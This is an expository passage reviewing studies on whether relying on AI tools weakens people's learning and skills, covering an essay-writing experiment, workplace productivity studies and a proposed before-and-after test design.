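An experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) compared people who wrote essays with a language model to people who wrote alone. As Kallel and El Louadi describe it, those who used the model showed weaker connectivity between brain regions, and most could not quote from their own essays afterwards. When they later wrote unaided, they did worse than people who had never used the AI. This is evidence that the AI users learned less, since they had done less of the work themselves.

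But it was a small, short laboratory study of one task, and neuroscientists disagree about whether weaker connectivity means weaker thinking. Acemoglu and colleagues give the study more weight, and they mention a study of Indonesian language students that reports similar effects over a longer time. Neither study shows that society knows less as a result, because a person who forgets an essay that a chatbot wrote may remember something else they did with the time saved.

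Studies of people at work are more positive. Kallel and El Louadi cite two of them. In an experiment by Noy and Zhang (2023), professionals wrote faster and better with an AI tool. In a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), customer-support staff solved customers' problems faster with AI, and the least experienced improved most. We can't tell from their results with the AI switched on whether they learned from its advice or only passed it on.

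The same problem affects much of the evidence from medicine and programming. Chanda and colleagues' physicians answered more questions correctly after seeing the AI's answers, and the software developers in He and colleagues' study doubled their output. Such results don't show whether people were learning from the AI or forgetting how to manage without it.

A fair test would measure the same people working alone before and after a long period of AI use, and compare them with similar people who had not used it. The comparison is needed because skills also change for other reasons, as Ibrahim and Zaki found with posts on Reddit. The test would also have to include beginners, who may never acquire a skill that experienced people keep. Acemoglu and colleagues mention a model by Enrique Ide in which companies automate entry-level work and novices then miss what they would have learned from experts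 on the job. In that case, nobody's skill would decline, and the loss would appear only when the experts retired.
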